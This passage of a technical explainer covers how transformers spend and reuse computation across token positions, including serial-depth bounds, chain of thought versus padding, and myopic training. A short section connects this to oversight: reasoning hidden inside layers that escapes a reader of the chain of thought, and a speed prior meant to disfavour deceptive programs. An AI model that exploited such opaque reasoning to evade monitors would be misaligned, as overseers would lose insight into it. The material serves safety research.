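# How transformers reuse computation across token positions, and what per-token cost measures miss

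## How a transformer spends computation on each token

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by passing each element through the same stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece. To write a paragraph, it predicts one piece, appends it to the text and predicts again.

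A standard transformer does the same amount of arithmetic for an easy token as for a hard one. It can also reuse results from earlier tokens when processing later ones. Together, these facts make it hard to say how much computation a particular answer took.

### The grid

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, typically short words or fragments of longer ones. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The computation can be viewed as a grid with one column per position, starting from the left, and one row per layer, starting from the bottom. Each cell is the work of one layer at one position. The network runs every layer at every position, so a 28-layer model processing 1,000 tokens fills all 28,000 cells.

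At each token position, the network turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds something to it. Researchers who study how these networks work internally call this running vector the residual stream. It holds 1,536 numbers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kaplan's *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) uses for experiments on saving computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass results to one another. Layers add to the stream and don't overwrite it, so whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues believe that part of the stream at one position is often reserved for information about other tokens, which is one reason they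 prefer "residual stream" to the older term "embedding".

Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feedforward block. The feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each column separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original size. In the 2017 model, the vector went from 512 numbers to 2,048 and back. Each layer's feedforward block has its own weights, which it uses at every position. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers often credit feedforward blocks with transforming features and recalling facts.

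### Attention and the causal mask

Attention moves information between columns. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave language models family stories to complete. In a short one, Michael's son is John, John's sister is Elizabeth, and the text stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relationship to Michael. The next token should be "daughter". The last token alone isn't enough to predict this, so attention has to bring information into the last column from the columns to its left.

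An attention head does the fetching, and each layer has many heads working in parallel. At every position $i$ the head multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ (after a normalisation step) by three learned matrices. This gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would help at this position, the key encodes what kind the position has to offer, and the value is the content that actually travels. The output at position $t$ is then

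$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The dot product $q_t\cdot k_i$ is large where query and key match. The exponentials and the division (together, the softmax) turn the scores into weights that add up to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors; without it, almost all the weight could land on a single position early in training, and learning would suffer. A fourth matrix maps $o_t$ back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds it there.

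In these formulas, $x_i$ is the stream at the input to the layer. A head can therefore use a result from an earlier column only if that column computed it in a lower layer. For example, a head in layer 10 can use what earlier columns have accumulated by the end of layer 9, but nothing they compute in layer 10 or above.

Both sums stop at $t$ because the causal mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier positions. Before the softmax, the network sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions, since the feedforward blocks and normalisation steps act on each position alone. *Sightline* (2026) uses this fact to trace which inputs affected an output. Some recent hybrid models replace part of the attention with state-space layers, which also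 carry information across positions.

So information in the grid travels up or to the right, and returns to the bottom only when the token that the model produces at the top of one column becomes the input to the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) start from this picture in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They argue that a transformer can do a vast amount of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence, unless it writes out intermediate steps as text. Writing out reasoning before an answer is called chain of thought.

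### Loss at every position

During training, the network outputs probabilities for the next token at the top of every column in a single pass. The training text already contains the actual next token, and the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these losses over all positions, so a text of 1,000 tokens supplies about a thousand predictions to learn from. Without the mask, each column could copy the next token from the column to its right instead of learning to predict it.

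Training minimizes the sum of the losses at all positions. The prediction at position 50 depends on what attention retrieves from positions 1 to 49, so the loss at position 50 also influences what the network learns to compute at those earlier positions. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) ask whether models learn to compute some information specifically for later tokens (pre-caching) or whether later tokens just use what the earlier predictions needed anyway (breadcrumbs).

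### The KV cache

During generation the columns arrive one at a time. Because of the causal mask, a new token changes nothing in the columns to its left, so the software never has to run them again. It stores the key and value vectors of every past position at every layer in the KV cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of cache management, describes two phases of serving a request. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. During decode, it produces one token per step. At each layer, a decode step compares a new query with all the stored keys and then adds one key and one value to the cache (in practice, a set of them for the layer's heads).

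Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calls the cache "write-once per token and read-forever". It is also large. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Counting keys and values separately, that makes

$$2\times 80\times 8\times 128\times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

for every token. A context of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 GB, on top of 140 GB for the model's weights.

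The key-value cache lets later positions reuse earlier computation. If the network computes something at position 20 and the value vectors there carry it, positions 21 and 9,000 can both retrieve it without repeating the work. The cache holds projections of the residual stream rather than the stream itself, so later positions can retrieve only the information that the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ preserve.

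### The same bill for every token

Kaplan points out that a transformer uses the same amount of computation to produce the word "the" in the middle of a stock phrase as to produce the final digit of a calculation. The network has no step that checks whether the next token is obvious. For a model with $P$ parameters, one pass takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations per token, or about 140 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model.

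The computation per token is not completely fixed, because the $2P$ figure leaves out the comparison of the new query with the stored keys, which grows with the length of the context. Singh puts this comparison at $4sd_h$ operations per head for $s$ stored tokens and head size $d_h$. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads in each of its 80 layers, so every token already in the context adds about 2.6 million operations to the processing of the next one. At around 53,000 tokens of context, the comparison takes as many operations as the rest of the pass. Over a whole response, Li and colleagues count $TS + T(T-1)/2$ reads of stored positions to generate $T$ tokens after a prompt of $S$ tokens. The computation for a token therefore depends on how many tokens precede it, but not on how hard it is to predict.

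Some architectures don't process every token in the same way. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to one or a few of many alternative feedforward blocks, which changes which weights process a token but keeps the amount of computation about the same. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) varied the amount as well, by training a small router that lets only some tokens into a given layer while the rest skip it unchanged. In their best-tuned version, every other layer admitted 12.5% of the tokens. The total computation is still set in advance, and the network learns only how to distribute it. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) describes a related model that learns how many times to apply a shared block to each token.

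Ordinary models can also stop early. Kaplan attached a small trained component, a readout, halfway up a 28-layer model and let the model emit a token from there whenever the readout was confident enough. At the same standard of agreement with the full model, 96% of tokens in arithmetic word problems could be emitted at the halfway point, compared with 8% in Chinese-language explanations. The arithmetic problems still needed the later layers, though. Even with a much stricter confidence threshold, the model solved only 10 of 60 with early stopping, compared with all 60 when it ran in full. Kaplan's explanation is that perhaps five tokens in a 200-token response carry the answer, so errors on them barely affect an average over all the tokens.

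Early stopping has a second difficulty. A token that stops at layer 14 writes no keys or values for layers 15 to 28, but later tokens need them. *River-LLM* (2026) calls this problem "KV Cache Absence". Engineers have to substitute for the missing entries or go back and run the skipped layers. Upper layers that seem unnecessary for a token's own prediction may still produce keys and values that later tokens use.

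### Why measure the share a behaviour uses

Knowing how much of a transformer's fixed computation per token a behaviour needs is useful, most obviously for saving money, but also for oversight. If a model can do a lot of reasoning within a few layers, someone reading its chain of thought may miss it.

A third reason comes from the theory of how training could produce deceptive models. A speed prior is a preference, in learning or in theory, for solutions that take less computation. The Alignment Forum post *Deception I ain't got time for that* explains the hope behind it: a program that only pretends to behave well has to spend computation on the pretence, so training that favours fast programs might select against it. In a standard transformer, however, the whole stack runs whatever the weights contain, and an honest program takes as long as a deceptive one. "Cheap" can then only mean that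 a behaviour uses a small part of the budget, and researchers have several ways to estimate that part:

- The first layer at which the answer can be decoded. The "logit lens" applies the model's final output step to the residual stream partway up; Curth and colleagues found family words readable from about two-thirds of the way up in every model they tried.
- The layers that can be removed. Researchers skip a layer and check how much the output changes.
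- Learned early stopping, as in Kaplan's experiment, which records where a trained rule would let the token leave the stack.
- The size of the circuit, or the length of its path. A circuit, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines it, is the path through the attention heads and MLPs that computes a behaviour.

People usually apply these measures at the position where the output appears. The resulting layer count is the per-token depth of the behaviour.

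A longer family story shows what that count would include. Stella is married to Kenneth, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. The text then asks for Juan's relation to Kenneth, and the correct next token is "grandson". Suppose a 28-layer model works out the relations as it reads. Its residual stream represents Gregory as Kenneth's son by the end of the second sentence, Jim as his grandson by the end of the third, and Juan as his grandson by the end of the fifth, all within the first 12 layers. At the final position, a single head in layer 13 copies "grandson" from the residual stream at Juan's position.

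The logit lens would place the answer, "grandson", at layer 13. Nearly all the layers at the final position might turn out to be removable, since that column did little more than a lookup. But the story is about 40 tokens long, so some 480 cells of the grid ran before the lookup. Measuring only the last column can't show how many of them contributed to the answer, or the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Wu and colleagues raise the same puzzle with a maths problem, asking at which position the computation behind the answer takes place. In the family story, almost all of it took place before the question arrived.

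## Total work and the longest chain of steps

In the family story about Juan and Kenneth, the model computed about 480 cells of the grid before one attention head retrieved "grandson" for the last column. The amount of computation behind the answer depends on whether we measure total work or serial depth. Total work is all the computation, across every position and layer, that a result depends on. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

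Parallel computing theorists distinguish the total number of operations from the longest chain of dependent ones, usually calling them "work" and "depth" (or "span"), because they limit speed in different ways. If a computation consists of $W$ operations, $p$ processors need at least $W/p$ steps, so adding processors lowers that limit. If it contains a chain of $D$ dependent operations, it takes at least $D$ steps, however many processors there are.

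### Adding eight numbers

Adding 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 from left to right takes seven additions. Each needs the running total from the one before, so the work and the depth are both seven. Adding in pairs is faster. Four people can do 3+1, 4+1, 5+9 and 2+6 at the same time, two people can add those results, and one person can add the last two sums. The work is still seven, but the depth is three. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes 1,023 additions and has a depth of ten.

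On the grid, with one number per position and one round of additions per layer, the columns hold these partial sums:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| After layer 1 | | 4 | | 5 | | 14 | | 8 |
| After layer 2 | | | | 9 | | | | 22 |
| After layer 3 | | | | | | | | 31 |

In layer 1, column 2 fetches the 3 from column 1 and adds its own 1, and so on. Information moves only up or to the right, so the causal mask doesn't block it. Seven of the 24 cells in those three layers do useful work.

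The obvious procedure for repeated squaring is strictly sequential. Starting from 3, squaring and keeping the remainder after division by 101 at each step gives 9, 81, 97, 16, 54, 88 and 68. These seven squarings form a chain of seven steps, because each needs the result of the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this task, with prime moduli below 1,000, as an example of a problem that resists parallel computation. Cryptographers conjecture that no one can shorten the chain when the modulus is the product of two large secret primes. A shortcut exists for a prime modulus, and the paper acknowledges that its version doesn't exactly meet the conditions of the hardness assumption.

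### Why no chain is longer than the stack

Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, with $l=0$ for the vector that enters the stack. In the definition that Li and colleagues use, layer $l$ makes two updates:

$$m_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_i^{(l-1)}\big),\qquad h_i^{(l)} = m_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{FF}_l\big(m_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The analysis leaves out normalisation, which acts on one position at a time and doesn't affect the argument. The bound on serial depth then follows in four steps.

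1. Put the first equation into the second. The state $h_i^{(l)}$ is a function of $h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_i^{(l-1)}$ and the fixed weights. Nothing from layer $l$ or above enters it, and nothing from positions to the right of $i$.
2. Draw an arrow from one cell of the grid to another whenever the second reads the output of the first. By step 1, every arrow climbs exactly one row. It may also move any number of columns to the right.
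3. A chain of dependent steps is a path along these arrows. Cells in row 1 read only the input vectors, so a chain ending there has one cell. If every chain ending in row $l-1$ has at most $l-1$ cells, then a chain ending in row $l$ has at most $l$, because its last arrow comes from row $l-1$.
4. The top row is row $L$, so no chain has more than $L$ cells.

The length of the longest path does not depend on the number of positions $T$. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) makes the same point in terms of circuits, where a longer input widens the computation but never deepens it. But the proof relies on step 1, which fails in some newer designs. For example, *Turbo Connection* (2026) links the top layer back to the bottom one, which lets the longest path grow with the number of tokens.

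Total work grows with the number of tokens, but the longest chain of steps does not. The top cell of the last column can depend on every cell in rows 1 to $L-1$, but on no other cell in row $L$. So one prediction uses at most $T(L-1)+1$ cells, including the top cell itself. For a 28-layer model reading 1,000 tokens, that is 27,001 cells, in chains of at most 28. The other 999 cells in the full grid are the top row of the earlier columns, which are used only for those columns' own predictions. With 2,000 tokens, one prediction uses at most 54,001 cells, and the chains are still at most 28.

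### The head-start mistake

When a 28-layer transformer processes a thousand-token prompt, the longest chain of steps is 28 layers, regardless of the number of tokens. Even if the columns for earlier tokens have finished all 28 layers before the last token arrives, the last column can't start from their final results. Each of its layers uses only what the earlier columns had computed by the end of the layer below, so the chain doesn't grow to thousands of layers.

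The KV cache holds keys and values for all 28 layers of every earlier column, but a head can use only what those columns computed in layers below its own. If an earlier column finished a result at layer 20, the new column can read it only from layer 21 on. That leaves the new column eight layers to use the result, the same number the earlier column had. Layers 1 to 20 of the new column can't access the result, no matter how long ago it was computed.

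In the family story, suppose the model works out at layer 4 that Gregory is Kenneth's son. The column for Jim can use this at layer 5 at the earliest. If the model then works out Adrian's place in the family from Jim's, and Juan's from Adrian's, those results arrive no sooner than layers 6 and 7, and the last column can read the answer no sooner than layer 8. Processing the sentences one after another doesn't remove this limit. A 28-layer model that resolves one link per layer could not get through forty such links, whether the story ran to 300 tokens or 30,000. A model that combined the links in pairs, as with the eight numbers, could resolve them in six rounds.

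Earlier tokens do let the model compute in parallel. Two sub-problems that need 14 layers each can run side by side in two columns, and a later column can combine the results at layer 15. If one column had to do both, they would compete for the same residual stream and feedforward blocks. Earlier columns can also do work that the last column would otherwise have to do, which is why a single head there was enough to produce "grandson".

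### Counting steps inside a layer

Layers are a rough unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation step should count as a layer, and whether an attention layer isn't "deeper" than a simple linear one. They avoid the problem by borrowing circuit depth from complexity theory. A circuit, in their version, is a network of small gates. A gate either combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a reasonably smooth function (smooth in pieces, at least) to a single number. The depth of a circuit is its longest path from input to output. The depth of a neural network $f_\theta$ is that of the shallowest circuit computing the same function:

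$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths in } C}\ \text{length of path}$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, a lookup table with an entry for every possible input could replace a very deep network.

For language models, certain nodes are marked as interpretable, meaning that a person can read what passes through them. In an ordinary model these are the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is serial depth counted only between interpretable nodes.

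Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound from the circuit that the network's own code describes. They use a depth-first search that starts at an interpretable node and works back through its inputs, stopping wherever it reaches another interpretable node. The depth of each node is its own cost plus the largest depth among its inputs. An operation on single numbers costs 1, and a sum of $n$ terms costs $\log_2 n$, rounded up, because a circuit can add the terms in pairs.

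A small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a nonlinearity. The second takes 4, because it multiplies, sums four terms in two rounds, and applies the nonlinearity. The output layer takes 3, one to multiply and two to sum, so the longest chain is 9 steps.

They did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. In the smallest model, a layer with a 512-token attention window takes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feedforward block, 68 for four normalisation steps and 2 for adding results to the stream. Layers with attention over the whole context take $151+2\log_2 T$ steps, because the circuit sums over $T$ positions twice, once to normalise the attention weights and once to combine the values.

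| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At the longest context | Added by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 | 2.7% |
| 4B | 34 | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 | 2.8% |
| 12B | 48 | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 | 3.2% |
| 27B | 62 | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 | 3.0% |

The longest context is about 32,000 tokens for the 1B model and 128,000 for the others. Only ten of the 27B model's layers attend to the whole context, which gives the factor of 20. Increasing the context from 512 to 128,000 tokens multiplies that model's grid by 250 but raises its depth bound by only 1.4%, from 11,502 to 11,662. Depth in this finer unit therefore grows slightly with context, while the number of layers stays fixed.

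Calculating the bound by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that does it in seconds. The program gives 14,856 for the 27B model, 27% above the bound calculated by hand, mainly because it misses shortcuts such as folding the addition of a constant into the sum before it. They also used it to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model of similar active size, and got 11,268 for Gemma and 4,096 for the other model. They suggest that mixtures of experts are shallower in general. But their example has 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they ran it at a context of 512 tokens, so the gap isn't all due to the experts.

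### Redwood's version

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first published a variant of the measure on its blog in September 2026. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a gate as any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns a single 32-bit value, and caps the circuit at $10^{26}$ gates.

The Redwood version's main change is to the definition of "readable". Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to judgement, whereas the Redwood version has a rule based on how the model was made. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce human-understandable output at the node. Developers must not have added outputs that lack such a meaning, or modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Nodes that meet these conditions are "natural-language-rooted", and the longest path between them is the NLS depth.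 Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave this depth unchanged, even when they turn the model's written reasoning into gibberish. That is a weakness for judging whether people can follow the reasoning, but it lets a developer work out the depth before training starts.

For a standard transformer in which every layer attends to the whole context, they give

$$\text{NLS depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 T\rceil+17\big)$$

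where $d$ is the length of the residual stream. With $d=4{,}000$, a layer costs 65 steps for a context of one token and 95 for a context of a billion.

For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get a depth of 1,954, less than half the 4,490 in the table above. Their figure is lower because their gates can absorb several operations at once, two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, and much of the normalisation runs alongside other work. A depth figure therefore means little without its counting convention. They recommend that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, counting both by the same rules.

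The paper also reports that depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters among open-weight models, and that none of those that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. It projects that depth will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

### What written tokens add

The bound of $L$ layers holds for a fixed input. When the model writes a token, the software feeds it back in at the bottom of the next column, and the chain can go up the stack again. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to 0. With 1,000 written tokens, Gemma 3 27B could in principle run a chain of more than 11 million steps, but its opaque serial depth stays at 11,662 because the chain passes through a readable token at least once every 11,662 steps. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token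 carries at most 18 bits from the top of one column to the bottom of the next, whereas the 27B model's residual stream has 5,376 numbers.

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes $N$ tokens before answering can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with $N$ gates can, if $N$ grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Their construction uses one token per gate. Attention fetches the gate's two input values from the prompt or the tokens already written, the feedforward block computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down. Without these intermediate tokens, and with numbers of fixed precision, such a transformer can only solve problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. No such circuit can tell whether a long string contains an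 odd number of ones.

A short chain of thought adds little because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain at once and keep the consistent one. If each token has two options, a chain of $\log_2 n$ tokens has only $n$ possible versions, where $n$ is the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also reports little gain from a logarithmic number of steps, but a real gain on sequential problems once the chain is as long as the input.

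Li and colleagues trained small transformers in three ways: on the final answer alone, on a written chain of intermediate results, and on "hints", where the model had to predict the intermediate results at the input positions but couldn't feed them back in. Hints train the earlier positions to compute partial results without adding passes through the layers to the chain of steps.

On addition modulo 7, which suits parallel computation, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths. On composing a sequence of permutations of five objects, only the models with a written chain did well. Accuracy without one was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing. On repeated squaring, a single layer was enough with a chain. The test of the chain models was somewhat artificial, because the researchers gave them the correct chain and measured how often they predicted every token of it, instead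 of letting them generate freely.

Composing permutations is associative, so the pairing trick also works for it, in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Li and colleagues prove that no fixed number of layers is enough for every length. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers did a related task, multiplying sequences of 8 to 128 group elements. Without a chain of thought, accuracy stayed high up to a length that grew with the number of layers, then fell to chance. Models that wrote out every running product solved the task at all tested lengths.

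He and colleagues also removed the chain of thought from open-weight reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence about serial depth, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on those problems. Models that have learned to reason in writing might also do badly without it for other reasons.

### What padding tokens add in theory

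Some researchers put blank tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. By the proof above, these can't lengthen the longest chain, because they add columns and every arrow still goes up one row. But they add room for parallel computation, and theorists have worked out exactly how much this increases what a transformer can compute.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, which is AC⁰ plus gates that take a majority vote. Their proof, which assumes a slightly idealised kind of attention, uses the padding tokens to store intermediate results. If a logical formula has $k$ variables, each of which can point to any of the $n$ input positions, there are $n^k$ ways to set the variables, and each setting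 gets its own padding token. Every token evaluates the innermost part of the formula for its setting, and each later layer evaluates the next part from the earlier results. "There is some position such that..." becomes an attention step that counts how many of the relevant tokens hold "true".

The number of layers must match the nesting depth of the formula, however much padding is added. With 1,000 input tokens and three variables, the construction needs a billion padding tokens, so we can infer little from the theorem about what a few hundred can do for a real model.

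*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses a more literal construction, in which each blank token represents one gate or one wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers simulate one layer of the circuit. The first copies the gates' outputs onto the wires, and the second combines the wires' values at the next gates. With fixed-precision numbers, padded transformers can compute every function in AC⁰, and unpadded ones provably cannot compute them all if the weights may differ from one input length to the next.

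London and Kanade also prove that, for any number of layers, a padded transformer with some larger number can solve problems that the shallower one can't solve with any polynomial amount of padding. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that what padded transformers can compute depends on numerical precision and depth, but not on the type of attention or on the width of the stream beyond a small minimum. Under standard conjectures, written reasoning is still more powerful than padding, although the model has to produce it one token at a time.

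Ordinary prompt tokens offer the same kind of room for computation as blanks, but the model also has to represent each ordinary token and make a prediction at its position. Whether trained models use blank positions is an empirical question.

### A bound on what is possible

These results set limits on what an architecture can do, but they don't measure what a trained model does with it. The figure of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B would be the same if training had left half the layers idle or if the weights were random.

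DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that a model can have a much longer chain of steps without doing much more work. Its NLS depth is much higher than that of similar models because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation loops of about 100 steps each, or about 12,200 steps in total. Each loop works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better one might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

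The bounds are also hard to apply to a particular task. Showing that a model must write out its reasoning requires an upper limit on the model's opaque depth and a lower limit on the depth of the task. The hand calculations give the upper limit, but for the lower limit, complexity theory mostly offers conjectures about how problems behave as they grow without limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in a standard model of step-by-step decisions, which low-depth circuits can't solve if those conjectures hold.

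Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a result without any conjecture, which *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses as motivation. A decoder with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, head size $d$ and $p$-bit numbers fails at composing $L$ functions in sequence whenever

$$H\cdot d\cdot p\ \le\ n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ measures the size of the input. For a single layer with one head of 64 numbers at 16 bits, the left side is 1,024. The theorem then applies only when $n$ is at least $1{,}024^{16}$, or about $10^{48}$, and each further layer raises the threshold steeply. For inputs of any realistic size, it rules out nothing.

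## Deliberate and incidental preparation for later tokens

Training affects what a transformer stores in its KV cache for later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained models without optimizing them to help later tokens, then measured how much worse they predicted than normally trained models, to find out how much of this stored information is pre-caching and how much is breadcrumbs.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

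"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" defines pre-caching as computing and storing features at one position because they should help later positions, even if the features are irrelevant to the present prediction. Breadcrumbs are features that serve the present prediction and also turn out to be useful later.

The family story could involve both pre-caching and breadcrumbs. At the end of "Jim is Gregory's son", the next token is probably a full stop. Working out there that Jim is Kenneth's grandson doesn't help predict the full stop, but it saves work when the question comes later, so a model that does this is pre-caching. Working out that Jim is a single person is a breadcrumb, because it helps predict "is" straight after the name, and a later column can use the same fact to choose "he" over "they".

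Wu and colleagues put "deliberately" in quotation marks when they describe pre-caching. A network has no intentions, so the word refers only to which prediction errors pushed the weights towards a feature during training. Errors on both the current token and later tokens will have shaped many features, because these features help a little with the current prediction and a lot with later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third source, circuit sharing, where a feature appears at a position that doesn't need it because the same weights learned it for other positions.

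With both breadcrumbs and pre-cached features, later positions reuse results computed at earlier positions instead of recomputing them. Evidence for breadcrumbs is therefore not evidence that later tokens are computed from scratch.

### How the loss at one position trains another

The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so changing one weight changes every column at once. To separate the effects, pretend that each position $i$ has its own copy of all the weights, $\theta_i$. Because of the causal mask, the loss at position $j$ depends only on the copies at positions 1 to $j$, and the total over a text of $n$ tokens is

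$$\ell(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_j)$$

Now set all the copies equal to the real, shared weights $\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for the copies:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j=\underbrace{\sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{present}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i<j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{future}}$$

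For four tokens, the terms form a triangle:

| Weights used at | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 | Loss at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | present | future | future | future |
| Position 2 | | present | future | future |
| Position 3 | | | present | future |
| Position 4 | | | | present |

The terms on the diagonal improve each column's own prediction. An off-diagonal term, $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$ with $i<j$, pushes the weights to compute things at position $i$ that would have lowered the loss at position $j$. In the family story, the gradient from the error on "grandson" flows back through attention to the column at "Jim". This gradient is the only thing in training that favours working out Jim's place in the family at that position. Because it travels through attention, it reaches only the parts of a column that other columns can read, which exclude the top layer's feedforward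 block.

A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms, which form the present part of the gradient, and 2,016 off-diagonal terms, which form the future part. Wu and colleagues measured both parts in Pythia-410M, an openly released language model with checkpoints saved throughout training, and found that the present part was consistently larger. The off-diagonal terms must therefore be small on average or largely cancel out. They conclude that the immediate prediction dominates training, which seems fair for any single step. Over a whole training run, though, a small gradient component that always points the same way can add up to more than a large one that keeps changing direction.

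### Myopic training

Myopic training keeps only the diagonal terms of the gradient. The forward pass is unchanged, so each column still reads from the columns to its left. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, treats the residual streams of earlier columns as constants, so no gradient flows from a column's prediction error into the columns before it.

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn an earlier column's residual stream into keys and values, could be treated as part of either the column that wrote the stream or the column that reads it. Wu and colleagues assign them to the reading column. Their myopic models can therefore still learn to search earlier columns for useful information, but they can't learn to put information there for later columns to use.

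Defining what such training aims for takes some care because the weights are shared. Choosing the weights that minimise each position's loss won't do, since changing them also changes the earlier columns, and that brings back the reward for preparation. Instead, weights $\tilde\theta$ count as myopic if

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

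The weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if no other choice of weights for the present column gives better predictions on average while the earlier columns keep using $\tilde\theta$.

Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms reaches such a solution under three conditions. The loss must have a single bowl shape (strong convexity), its slope must not change too abruptly, and it must depend more on the weights in the present column than on those in earlier ones. The theorem makes their interpretation of the experiments reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee the same result in real training, because neural networks don't meet the first condition.

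### The gap, the bonus and the malus

The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic weights and the best weights of any kind:

$$\text{gap}=\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}}\ell(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta)\;-\;\min_{\theta}\ \ell(\theta,\dots,\theta)\ \ge 0$$

The myopia gap can't be negative, because the second minimum is taken over a set of weights that includes the myopic ones. The gap is a property of an architecture and a dataset together, not of any particular trained model. Nobody can find either minimum in practice, so experimenters train one model myopically and one normally, then subtract the normal model's loss from the myopic model's.

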